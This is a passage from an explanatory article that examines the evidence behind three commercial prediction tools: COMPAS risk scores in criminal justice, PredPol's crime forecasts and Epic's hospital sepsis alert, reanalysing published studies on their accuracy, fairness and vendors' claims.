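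The vendor's case rests on the bottom row of the table. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objected to several of the journalists' methods, including their regression models, but mainly to their use of error rates that ignore the two groups' different base rates. It argued that the risk scales were equally accurate for black and white people. Flores and colleagues also found about the same AUC for both groups, as had ProPublica, which reported concordances of 0.623 for black defendants and 0.625 for white defendants.

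The two sides were measuring different things, and arithmetic prevents a tool like COMPAS from satisfying both. The formula for precision can be rearranged to give the false positive rate:

false positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same precision, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Putting ProPublica's percentages into the formula shows that about half of the black defendants and two-fifths of the white defendants had a new arrest. Take two imaginary groups of 1,000 people with those base rates, and a tool that catches 60% of the people who go on to have a new arrest:

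| | Group A | Group B, if precision is equal | Group B, if the false positive rate is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 160 | 240 |
| Precision | 60% | **60%** | 50% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% | **40%** |

In the middle column, a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, which is the standard the vendor defended, but people who are not rearrested are flagged 1.5 times as often in Group A as in Group B. The last column removes that gap, but a flag is then wrong 50% of the time in Group B, compared with 40% in Group A. The only way to equalise both measures is to let sensitivity differ. The tool would have to flag 360 of the 400 people in Group B who are rearrested, so it would miss 10% of them while missing 40% in Group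 A. Only equal base rates or perfect predictions would remove the conflict.

The gap in false positive rates in Broward County was wider than in the example, at 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Black defendants there generally had higher scores, so a single threshold flagged a larger share of them, whether or not they were later arrested again. Among defendants who were arrested again, it had flagged 72% of those who were black and 52% of those who were white.

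ProPublica was right that black defendants who did not reoffend were flagged more often than white defendants who did not, and the vendor was right that flagged defendants of both races were about equally likely to reoffend. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being flagged anyway. Equalising the false positive rates would generally require a different threshold for each race or a less informative score, and a court can't determine from more data whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

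Both sides also used arrests to measure reoffending. Larson and colleagues quote a suggestion from a 2013 study of another risk tool that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. Equal precision would then show that COMPAS predicts arrests equally well for both races, but not necessarily reoffending.

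The vendor's own standard, that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, can be checked in the Florida State figures from six years earlier. These are the shares with a new arrest within a year:

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18.8% | 38.7% | 58.5% |
| Black | 18.2% | 38.9% | 62.7% |
| Men | 19.5% | 42.2% | 62.1% |
| Women | 11.2% | 19.6% | 51.3% |

The same COMPAS score corresponds to about the same likelihood of a new arrest across racial groups, but not for women and men. A woman with a medium score was about as likely to have a new arrest as a man with a low one. The study included few women, but ProPublica found a similar gap in its later data, where 47.5% of the women rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. An AUC for the whole population doesn't show this difference. Northpointe sold a separate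 version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### Strangers did about as well

Northpointe told users in its guide that "objective statistical assessments are, in fact, superior to human judgment", citing research on such tools in general. In a January 2018 paper, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS itself against people with no training. They drew 1,000 defendants from the Broward data and described each briefly, giving sex, age, current charge and earlier adult and juvenile offences. They paid 400 people recruited online to read 50 descriptions each and predict who would reoffend within two years.

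Individual participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65%. When Dressel and Farid took the majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%. A statistical model that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. None of these figures is impressive, since predicting no new arrest for every defendant would have been right 52% of the time.

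The comparison mattered because COMPAS takes staff time. According to Blomberg and colleagues, Broward County assigned about sixteen staff to the interviews, which took around twenty minutes each and ran through the night. If two facts from a court file predict new arrests equally well, the county needed a reason other than prediction to pay for collecting more information.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that Dressel and Farid's paper in that journal had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs to predict reoffending. The risk score uses only six, it said, and most of the other questions concern treatment needs. The correction is fair, but the company also conceded by making it that most of the questionnaire adds nothing to the risk score, so an agency that wants only a risk prediction could skip those questions.

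equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested the two-question model on the same people. A model with two inputs has little room to fit the quirks of thousands of defendants, so this can't explain much of its accuracy. A better version of the objection is that the simple model was fitted to Broward County, while COMPAS came from elsewhere. The simple model had home advantage, and nobody knows from this study how it would do in Ohio.

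Finally, the company argued that the result confirmed COMPAS's "good predictability", because pooling many opinions is a well-known way to make strong predictions. This argument has some merit, since a court has one judge rather than twenty strangers, and the average stranger did slightly worse than the software. But Dressel and Farid were asking whether the score beats the alternatives, while equivant was defending the claim that it ranks people well, which they had not really disputed.

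Academic researchers gave stronger replies. Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the same answers and confirmed that the strangers' pooled predictions did well on the usual measures, with 67.0% accuracy and an AUC of 0.709. He then treated the share of people who voted "yes" as a probability and checked its calibration. The crowd was overconfident. When nearly everyone agreed on whether a defendant would reoffend, they were wrong more often than such agreement implied. Ordinary statistical models gave more reliable probabilities, which matter to a court that wants, for example, to release people whose risk is below 20%.

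Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the original experiment was too easy for people. Participants saw only a few facts, all of them relevant, and learned after each guess whether they were right. Judges have to decide what is relevant in lawyers' statements and a defendant's manner in court, and they often never find out whether the defendant reoffended. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied these conditions.

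Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result under the original conditions, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. When they asked about violent crime, for which only 11% of the defendants had a new arrest, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them the base rate. Lin and colleagues point out that a rule predicting that nobody will reoffend would also be right 89% of the time.

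Their most convincing evidence concerns the LSI-R. In one state where few people returned to prison, the researchers gave participants ten extra facts about each person, such as their work and drinking, but no feedback. The half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who reoffended, barely better than picking at random. The half that the LSI-R rated riskiest contained 74%.

These are good arguments for using statistics, but weaker ones for using COMPAS. Bansak compared the crowd with models he had fitted himself, and the best result in Lin and colleagues' work came from a competitor's product. On the original Broward question, their own simple model, which used the same five facts as the participants, was right 68% of the time and COMPAS 65%. None of these experiments involved judges, so they don't show whether the software would improve on the people who make the decisions.

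### A jail in New Mexico

Some jails also use COMPAS to help decide where to house people, based on predictions of who will break the rules inside. The Bernalillo County jail in New Mexico uses it to sort inmates into minimum, medium and maximum security. Northpointe's researchers validated it there in 2020. Severson, at the University of New Mexico, tested it again for the jail, using records of 40,170 bookings from April 2021 to the end of 2024. The study is a draft dated January 2026 and still has inconsistencies. For example, the share of recorded incidents that ended in a guilty finding is 79.8% in the text but 47.9% in a table.

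Severson found an AUC of 0.585, only slightly better than guessing. Of the bookings that led to an infraction, 8.8% had been assigned to maximum security. Of all bookings assigned to maximum security, 26.6% led to an infraction, compared with 14.4% of bookings overall.

This result is not comparable with the 0.68 from 2009, because breaking jail rules is a different outcome from committing a new crime. Severson cites a usual range of 0.55 to 0.71 for tools that predict misconduct in custody. He also points out that reducing the underlying score to three levels loses detail and probably lowers the AUC.

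Another feature of the data makes it look better. People in maximum security stayed for 63 days on average and people in minimum security for 22, so they had far more time to get into trouble. This is how the levels compare once time is taken into account:

| Security level | Bookings with any infraction | Infractions per 1,000 inmates per 30 days | Had a first infraction by day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
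| Minimum | 9.9% | 235 | 20.0% |
| Medium | 16.6% | 240 | 21.5% |
| Maximum | 26.6% | 276 | 26.3% |

The figures rise steeply in the left-hand column and gently in the other two. Per day in jail, people in maximum security committed 17% more infractions than people in minimum security, and the medium and minimum groups barely differed. Severson writes in the discussion that maximum-security bookings had nearly three times the misconduct rate after adjusting for time in jail, which doesn't match these figures. The true difference in risk could still be larger than 17%, because closer supervision in maximum security may prevent some infractions.

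Severson mostly followed the design of the vendor's 2020 study but did not report that study's accuracy figures, so readers can't tell from the draft whether COMPAS got worse at the jail or was always this weak there. He concluded that the jail should keep using COMPAS alongside staff judgment and observation.

Whether the New Mexico AUC of 0.585 counts as a pass depends on the scale used, and the vendor has used more than one. In 2009 Northpointe's researchers described AUCs between 0.60 and 0.70, including their own 0.68, as "low to moderate". By 2019, according to Severson, equivant was calling anything above 0.64 "good" and anything from 0.55 to 0.63 "fair", much like a scale that two outside researchers had published in 2013. On the later scale, the 2009 result is "good" and the New Mexico result, which is below the 2009 range, is "fair".

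## PredPol, software that forecast where crime would occur

PredPol was a commercial product that gave police a daily forecast of which blocks were likely to have crime. It scored places and used no information about individuals, unlike Chicago's list of people likely to shoot or be shot. The company started in California in 2012, sold forecasts to dozens of police forces and renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. According to Upturn, it claimed its predictions were "twice as accurate as those made through existing best practices". Its founders had a randomised trial to support this. In the best-known independent evaluation, fewer than one prediction in 200 matched a reported crime. The two results conflict less than they seem to, and neither shows whether the software was better than an ordinary map of past crime.

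### From crime reports to boxes

PredPol divided a city into squares about 500 feet (150 metres) on a side and scored each one using only the type, place, date and time of past crimes. *Who Benefits from the Crime?* (Benbouzid, 2016) traces the method to earthquake research. A burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while, just as an earthquake sets off aftershocks.

The founders, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, published the formula with five co-authors in the report of their trial, *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). For each square it reads:

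expected crimes per day = μ + the sum, over past crimes there, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the square's long-run rate, θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω is how fast that effect fades. If a square averages 0.02 burglaries a day and θ and ω are both 0.1, a burglary yesterday raises today's expected number by 0.009, or almost half. After a month, the same burglary adds only 0.0005.

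Police records don't show which crimes are "aftershocks", so the software starts by guessing values for μ, θ and ω. It uses them to calculate the probability that an earlier crime triggered each later one, re-estimates the three values from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates barely change. In the trial, it did this at 4 a.m. every day using the previous 365 days of reports, then mapped the 20 highest-scoring squares for each shift. Officers were supposed to spend their spare time on shift in these squares and deter crime by being seen.

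If θ is zero, the formula ranks squares by how much crime they had in the past, as an ordinary hotspot map does. The "More" in the company's slogan, "More Than a Hotspot Tool", refers to the aftershock term.

### The founders' trial

Five of the trial's seven authors held stock in PredPol, and the other two worked for the police forces that took part. The trial was therefore an evaluation by the vendor and the police forces using its software, though in some ways a careful one. American science and military research agencies paid for the work.

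Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy with "silent tests", counting crimes in boxes that officers had not been told to patrol. The software and a police crime analyst each chose 20 boxes per 12-hour shift.

| Police division | Share of area inside the boxes | Share of crimes in the software's boxes | Share of crimes in the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, England | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% |
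| Sevenoaks, England | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.32% | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The software correctly predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did, so "twice as accurate" is fair for Los Angeles but overstates the result for Maidstone. More than 90% of crimes happened outside the predicted boxes. The analysts were also a weak benchmark. They spent hours a day on their maps, but none of the three did detectably better than a simple count of the past week's crimes.

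The second part of the trial tested whether the software reduced crime. It covered 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the software and an analyst drew separate maps, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map.

The paper reports that patrols using the software's maps reduced crime by 7.4%, an estimate based on comparing daily crime with the time officers spent in the boxes marked for patrol. On days when officers used the software's maps, each additional 1,000 minutes in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. On days when they used analysts' maps, the reduction was about half a crime, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

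The trial doesn't show that the software's maps prevented more crime than the analysts' maps. The gap between the two estimates is 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of 0.67 for that gap, so it could easily be due to chance. The 7.4% figure compares patrolling the boxes with not patrolling them at all. The trial also did not randomise patrol time. Officers had less of it on days with many calls, which may also have been days with more crime, so some of the apparent effect could have arisen without any deterrence.

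What the trial did randomise was the map, and the paper's counts allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of day:

| Los Angeles division | Crimes per day, software's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

(For Southwest, the analyst column uses the total from the silent test, because the field-test total omits shifts for which the analyst drew too few boxes.)

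Crime was about 1% lower on days when police used the software's forecasts, a difference well within the range of chance. The paper's estimates imply a gap of about 4%, which a trial of this size would probably not have detected, so the software may have helped a little. But the evidence that it prevented more crime than the analysts did is weak.

Official ratings were more favourable. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, rates this one "Promising" based on this trial alone, and wrongly describes the difference from the analysts' patrols as statistically significant. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, an entry in a database for police, rates the study "Very Rigorous" and the method "Effective".

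### "2.1X"

The company used the trial heavily in sales. Brantingham's *PredPol is not a Black Box*, a set of slides found in New York police records, includes a bar chart titled "head-to-head crime reduction" in which PredPol beats "LAPD Hotspotting" by "2.1X". A buyer couldn't tell from the slide that the analysts' bar was indistinguishable from zero, and that the ratio was therefore close to meaningless.

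Other sales material relied on drops in crime after a city bought the product. PredPol's 2014 press release, *Predictive Policing Technology Dramatically Reducing Crime in Large & Small Communities*, cited drops of 20% in Foothill and 19% in Atlanta, without comparing them with places that didn't use the software. The company also advertised a 12% drop during Foothill's first six months with the software. If those were the six months of the trial, officers had the analyst's map instead of PredPol's on half of the days, and crime was the same whichever map they had.

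During its launch phase, PredPol also offered a 60% discount to police departments that agreed to promote the product. Benbouzid describes a leaked contract from this period with police in Modesto, California.

### Predictions that nobody used

In 2021 journalists at The Markup, a donor-supported news organisation, found PredPol's predictions for dozens of police departments through a link on the Los Angeles police website. Their *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined which neighbourhoods the software had picked, but did not test its accuracy, which would also have required knowing where officers had gone. If police visit a predicted location and no crime follows, the prediction may have been wrong or the visit may have prevented the crime, and it is impossible to tell which from crime reports alone.

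Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, paid $20,500 for its first year of the software, but officials said they never used it to direct patrols. The city had accidentally run a silent test, in which predictions are recorded but not acted on. Officers entered only 129 of the 23,760 predicted boxes between February and December 2018, apparently by coincidence. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) excluded those and compared the other 23,631 with crime reports that the city released to its reporters.

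A prediction counted as correct if a crime of the predicted type was reported inside the box during the shift the prediction covered. The software forecast robbery and aggravated assault together, and 32 of those 5,722 predictions (0.6%) were correct. About 0.1% of burglary predictions were correct. The Markup found that the software had predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it forecast.

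The reporters made it easier for predictions to count as correct by using boxes 600 feet wide instead of 500, to allow for imprecise addresses. They also checked hundreds of locations by hand. However, a correct prediction was counted as wrong if nobody reported the crime. A federal survey found that only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police, so with complete records the 0.6% might have been closer to 1.4%. Geolitica did not respond to the findings or to repeated requests for comment.

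### How often a random box would have been right

The 0.6% success rate looks damning partly because the crimes were so rare that no forecast could have scored high. Plainfield received 80 boxes a day and had about one relevant crime a day. If every robbery and assault had fallen inside exactly one box, the success rate would have been only 2.4%. The rate was similarly low in the founders' own trial, the silent test in Southwest Los Angeles on which they based the claim of doubled accuracy. In that test, 46 crimes fell in about 4,680 of the software's boxes, so at most 1% of the boxes were correct.

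A fairer measure is lift, here the success rate divided by the rate for boxes placed at random. The Markup did not publish a random rate. The estimate below is a separate calculation from its counts, and assumes that Plainfield covers about six square miles:

chance that a random box is right = crimes of that type per day × share of the day covered × box area ÷ city area

A 600-foot box covers about 1/465 of the city. Each box applied to one of four overlapping shifts, each lasting 11 hours 15 minutes, or 47% of a day. With 139 robberies and assaults over the 297-day test, a randomly placed box had about a 0.047% chance of containing one during its shift ((139 ÷ 297) × 0.47 ÷ 465).

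| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Predictions tested | 5,722 | about 10,100 |
| Chance that a random box is right | 0.047% | 0.039% |
| Correct predictions expected by chance | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Actual correct predictions | 32 | 8 to 15 |
| Lift | 12 | 2 to 4 |

The burglary figure is a range because The Markup reports eight burglaries anticipated and a success rate rounded to 0.1%, but not the number of correct boxes.

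The calculation also assumes that crimes are spread evenly across shifts and that a random box could land anywhere in the city, including parks and railway lines. If a third of Plainfield were land where nobody could be robbed, the lift for robbery and assault would fall from 12 to 8. Some of PredPol's boxes also overlapped, so its 32 correct predictions covered only 20 separate incidents. Random boxes would rarely overlap, so counting incidents instead of predictions gives a lift of about 7.

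The Markup wrote that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". That is about right for burglary, where the software had eight hits against four expected by chance, a difference that could be luck. It is unfair for robbery and assault, where the software did far better than chance, although it was still wrong 178 times for every time it was right.

### The map it had to beat

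Police don't choose where to patrol at random, so beating chance is a weak test of the software. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Choosing those blocks would have given a lift of 11, or 11 times the crime expected by chance. That figure relies on hindsight and covers all types of crime, but it suggests that a good list of high-crime blocks might have done as well in Plainfield as the software did. Nobody has published that comparison for Plainfield, although The Markup has released its data and code.

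The founders' trial doesn't provide the missing evidence, because the paper doesn't compare the software with a plain map of the same year of crime data. The software beat maps of the past three and seven days, but those maps used much less data. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier studies on historical data, one of them by Mohler, in which similar models beat standard hotspot maps. But their own results suggest that the forecasts depended mostly on each place's long-run crime rate. In Southwest Los Angeles, 97% of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there a month later.

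Two outside checks in France produced results unfavorable to the company. In *Étude critique d'un système d'analyse prédictive appliqué à la criminalité*, a student report from Grenoble, Benslimane (2014) tried to match Mohler's published results on gun crime in Chicago with a basic method that ranked squares by their past crimes and updated the ranking daily. Over the range of squares that Mohler recommended for Chicago, the basic method scored 0.559 on a version of the AUC and Mohler's model scored 0.557, with a margin of error of 0.01.

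Benbouzid asked David Marsan, the seismologist whose work had influenced the company's method, to try his own algorithm on Chicago burglaries. The aftershock effect accounted for only 1.7% of future burglaries in Marsan's best model, and he expressed "strong doubts" that such models could outperform simple hotspot maps on these data.

Neither check used PredPol's code, which the company kept secret, and both used data from a single city. Benslimane also had to read Mohler's scores off a published graph. But the company was charging for an improvement over ordinary maps and was in the best position to demonstrate one.

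### What became of it

Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told The Markup that the department hardly used the software, if at all, and dropped it for that reason. The company's website still carried praise from a former Plainfield sergeant, who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. In Elgin, Illinois, police chief Ana Lalley wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. When her department raised this, the company warned that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

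The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (March 2019) found the patrol records too unreliable to show whether the product worked in Los Angeles, where the trial had taken place. Time spent in the boxes had risen by 41% in a year while vehicle crime fell by 3%. But for one division, one system recorded 3,877 hours in the boxes and another recorded 901. About 74% of visits in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. Two of the most-visited boxes contained police buildings.

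The Office of the Inspector General drew no conclusion about the software's effectiveness and recommended that the police department look for independent evaluations. The department was getting the software free at the time. Seven months later, the department announced changes to the programme (Los Angeles Times, 2019), and by late 2021 it no longer had a contract.

The company had meanwhile started to play down forecasting. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told KQED, a California broadcaster, that prediction was "only a small part of what we do". By 2022 it was offering police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service. Only the most expensive included automatic patrol guidance, and San Ramon bought the cheapest.

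Geolitica was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a patrol-planning product called Resource Router. SoundThinking had bought HunchLab, another crime-forecasting company, in 2018, but told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code.

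## Epic's hospital sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection, in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and doctors "still miss a lot of patients with sepsis", according to Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

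Epic Systems sells electronic health record software that serves about 54% of American patients. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which used those records to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on. Hospitals stored each sepsis score alongside the patient's later test results and treatment, so researchers could test the model on hundreds of thousands of patients. The first version did much worse than Epic had reported, but the second has done about as well as reported on the same measure.

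### How the model scored a patient

The first version was a logistic regression, an old and simple method for estimating a probability. It gives each fact in the record a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total like this:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Epic's model added up weighted facts about a patient and converted the total into a probability of sepsis. A total of −3 gives about 5%, and a total of 0 gives 50%. The facts covered demographic details, laboratory results and medication, including whether the patient was on antibiotics. Epic fitted the weights to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. The model gave every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

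Epic told customers that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) traces these figures to a "model brief" on a website that only Epic's customers can open. The range came from three sites, and the brief gave no overall figure.

### 6,971 alerts in Michigan

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of the model. They had no part in building or selling the software, but they were not complete outsiders. Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the university's health system, which was using the model at the time, so a bad result did not reflect well on their employer.

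They used the scores of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, or 7%. Counting only scores from before the onset of sepsis, the team found an AUC of 0.63. The hospital had set its alert threshold at 6, and the published counts are enough to rebuild the full table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
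| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all patients. Its sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552 patients with sepsis) and its precision was 12% (843 of 6,971 flagged patients), so staff had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Since 7% of all patients had sepsis, flagged patients were only 1.8 times as likely to have it as the average patient. These figures assume that staff respond only to the first alert for each patient. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that if staff reassessed patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case.

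The Michigan team also compared the alerts with what staff were already doing. Of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged, 660 received antibiotics on time (before onset or within three hours after it) and 183 did not. About 60% of the patients the model missed also received antibiotics on time. In total, roughly 870 patients received antibiotics late or not at all, and the model had flagged about a fifth of them. For each of these patients it flagged, it raised 37 other alerts.

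### Whose definition of sepsis

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to two choices Epic made when it developed the model.

Epic had used billing codes as the outcome label, counting a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the same illness may be coded as sepsis in one and not in another. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised probably has no code for it, so in a test based on billing, the model's failure to flag that patient would count as correct. The Michigan researchers instead searched the records for evidence of infection and organ damage, using criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

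Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. This trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is of limited use to them. The Michigan team instead used the time the patient met the medical criteria for sepsis.

How sepsis is defined seems to affect the results a great deal. Dutta and colleagues describe a study by Cull and colleagues (2023) that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the same model, at the top of Epic's range. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong given its definition of sepsis. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he said. He objected that a definition based on billing codes is imprecise and isn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

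### A warning after the doctor already knew

Even the AUC of 0.63 partly reflected warnings that came too late to help. The 2021 study counted scores until a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but doctors often act on a suspicion before then. Suppose a patient arrives at noon and scores 3. At one o'clock a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The next time the model runs, the score rises to 9 because the antibiotics are now in the record. At three o'clock, test results show that the kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the criteria. If every score before three o'clock counts, the model gets credit for a warning nearly two hours early, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

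This is leakage from clinicians' own actions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured its effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They also worked at Michigan, and Singh was one of them. Cisco Research, the National Science Foundation and a university programme funded the study. It covered 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

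The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times and changed only which scores counted:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first of these orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's accuracy on the same patients is excellent in the top row but falls so far by the bottom row that its precision equals the base rate, so an alert gave staff no information. Accuracy fell most when the researchers excluded scores from after the first blood culture order, which doctors tend to place when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, told the University of Michigan that the model's data may encode, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

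Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, leaving out the doctors' orders that could cause leakage. Its AUC still fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Prediction is harder early in a hospital stay partly because less information exists then.

The 0.47 may also slightly understate how well the model ranks patients. The researchers used each patient's highest score. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days, while half of those with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, so patients without sepsis generally had more chances to reach a high score. Using the highest score is still a fair way to count false alarms, which accumulate over a long stay.

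The timing was no better at two county emergency departments in Houston, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied 145,885 visits from 2023 for *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024). Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Of the 7,183 alerts, 550 were followed by sepsis within six hours, a precision of 7.6%. The paper reports a sensitivity of 14.7%, but this excludes 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts came outside the six-hour window. Including them lowers the sensitivity to 10%.

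### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study. According to Healthcare Innovation, a spokesperson told Wired that the system had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives" and that Michigan had used a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms.

Michigan's choice of 6 as the alert threshold can't explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC covers every possible threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* noted that 6 was within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. EHRIntelligence describes a study of five hospitals that compared the model with simple bedside checklists. At thresholds of 8 to 10, the model had the better balance of accuracy, but it missed more cases than two of the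 checklists and warned later.

The claim that the alerts save lives is separate from the claim that the model predicts sepsis accurately, because a model with a poor AUC could still save lives if its alerts made staff more vigilant. Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Cull and colleagues reported a larger reduction, with the odds of dying in hospital 44% lower after the alerts began.

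Dutta and colleagues warn that Cull and colleagues' before-and-after comparison has a high potential for bias. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that pays more attention to sepsis may start to record milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 severe cases a year, and 20 patients die. If staff begin recording another 50 mild cases, of whom one dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% although the hospital has prevented no deaths. In another study, Burgin and colleagues found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the model was in use.

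### Nine hospitals, nine results

Michigan's result could have reflected something peculiar to Michigan. Lyons and colleagues (2023) therefore tested the first version at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained the separate results from them, shown here in order of how common sepsis was:

| Share of patients with sepsis | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
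|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

At all nine hospitals, the model's AUC was below 0.76, the low end of the range Epic reported. The model did worst at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, where it was barely better than guessing. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

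The likelier explanation is that hospitals with a lot of sepsis have very sick patients in general, since a high base rate doesn't lower the AUC by itself. Someone recovering from chemotherapy may have a fast pulse and abnormal blood results without having sepsis, which makes them hard to tell apart from someone who has it. Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis models might be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. But nine hospitals are too few to separate the possible causes, and the one with an AUC of 0.60 had an unremarkable sepsis rate.

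Patel and colleagues combined these results with the two from Michigan and got an average AUC of 0.65, with a 95% range of 0.61 to 0.70. That range doesn't overlap with Epic's, although the average leaves out the 0.83 that Cull and colleagues found.

### Version 2

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Epic also changed the outcome label from billing codes to Sepsis-3, a medical definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own patients' data.

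Version 2 has done much better in outside hands. The largest test is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study, so they had no history of going easy on Epic, though all four of the health systems in the new study use the model. They report that Epic's own tests gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. These are the outside results, taking one score per hospital visit:

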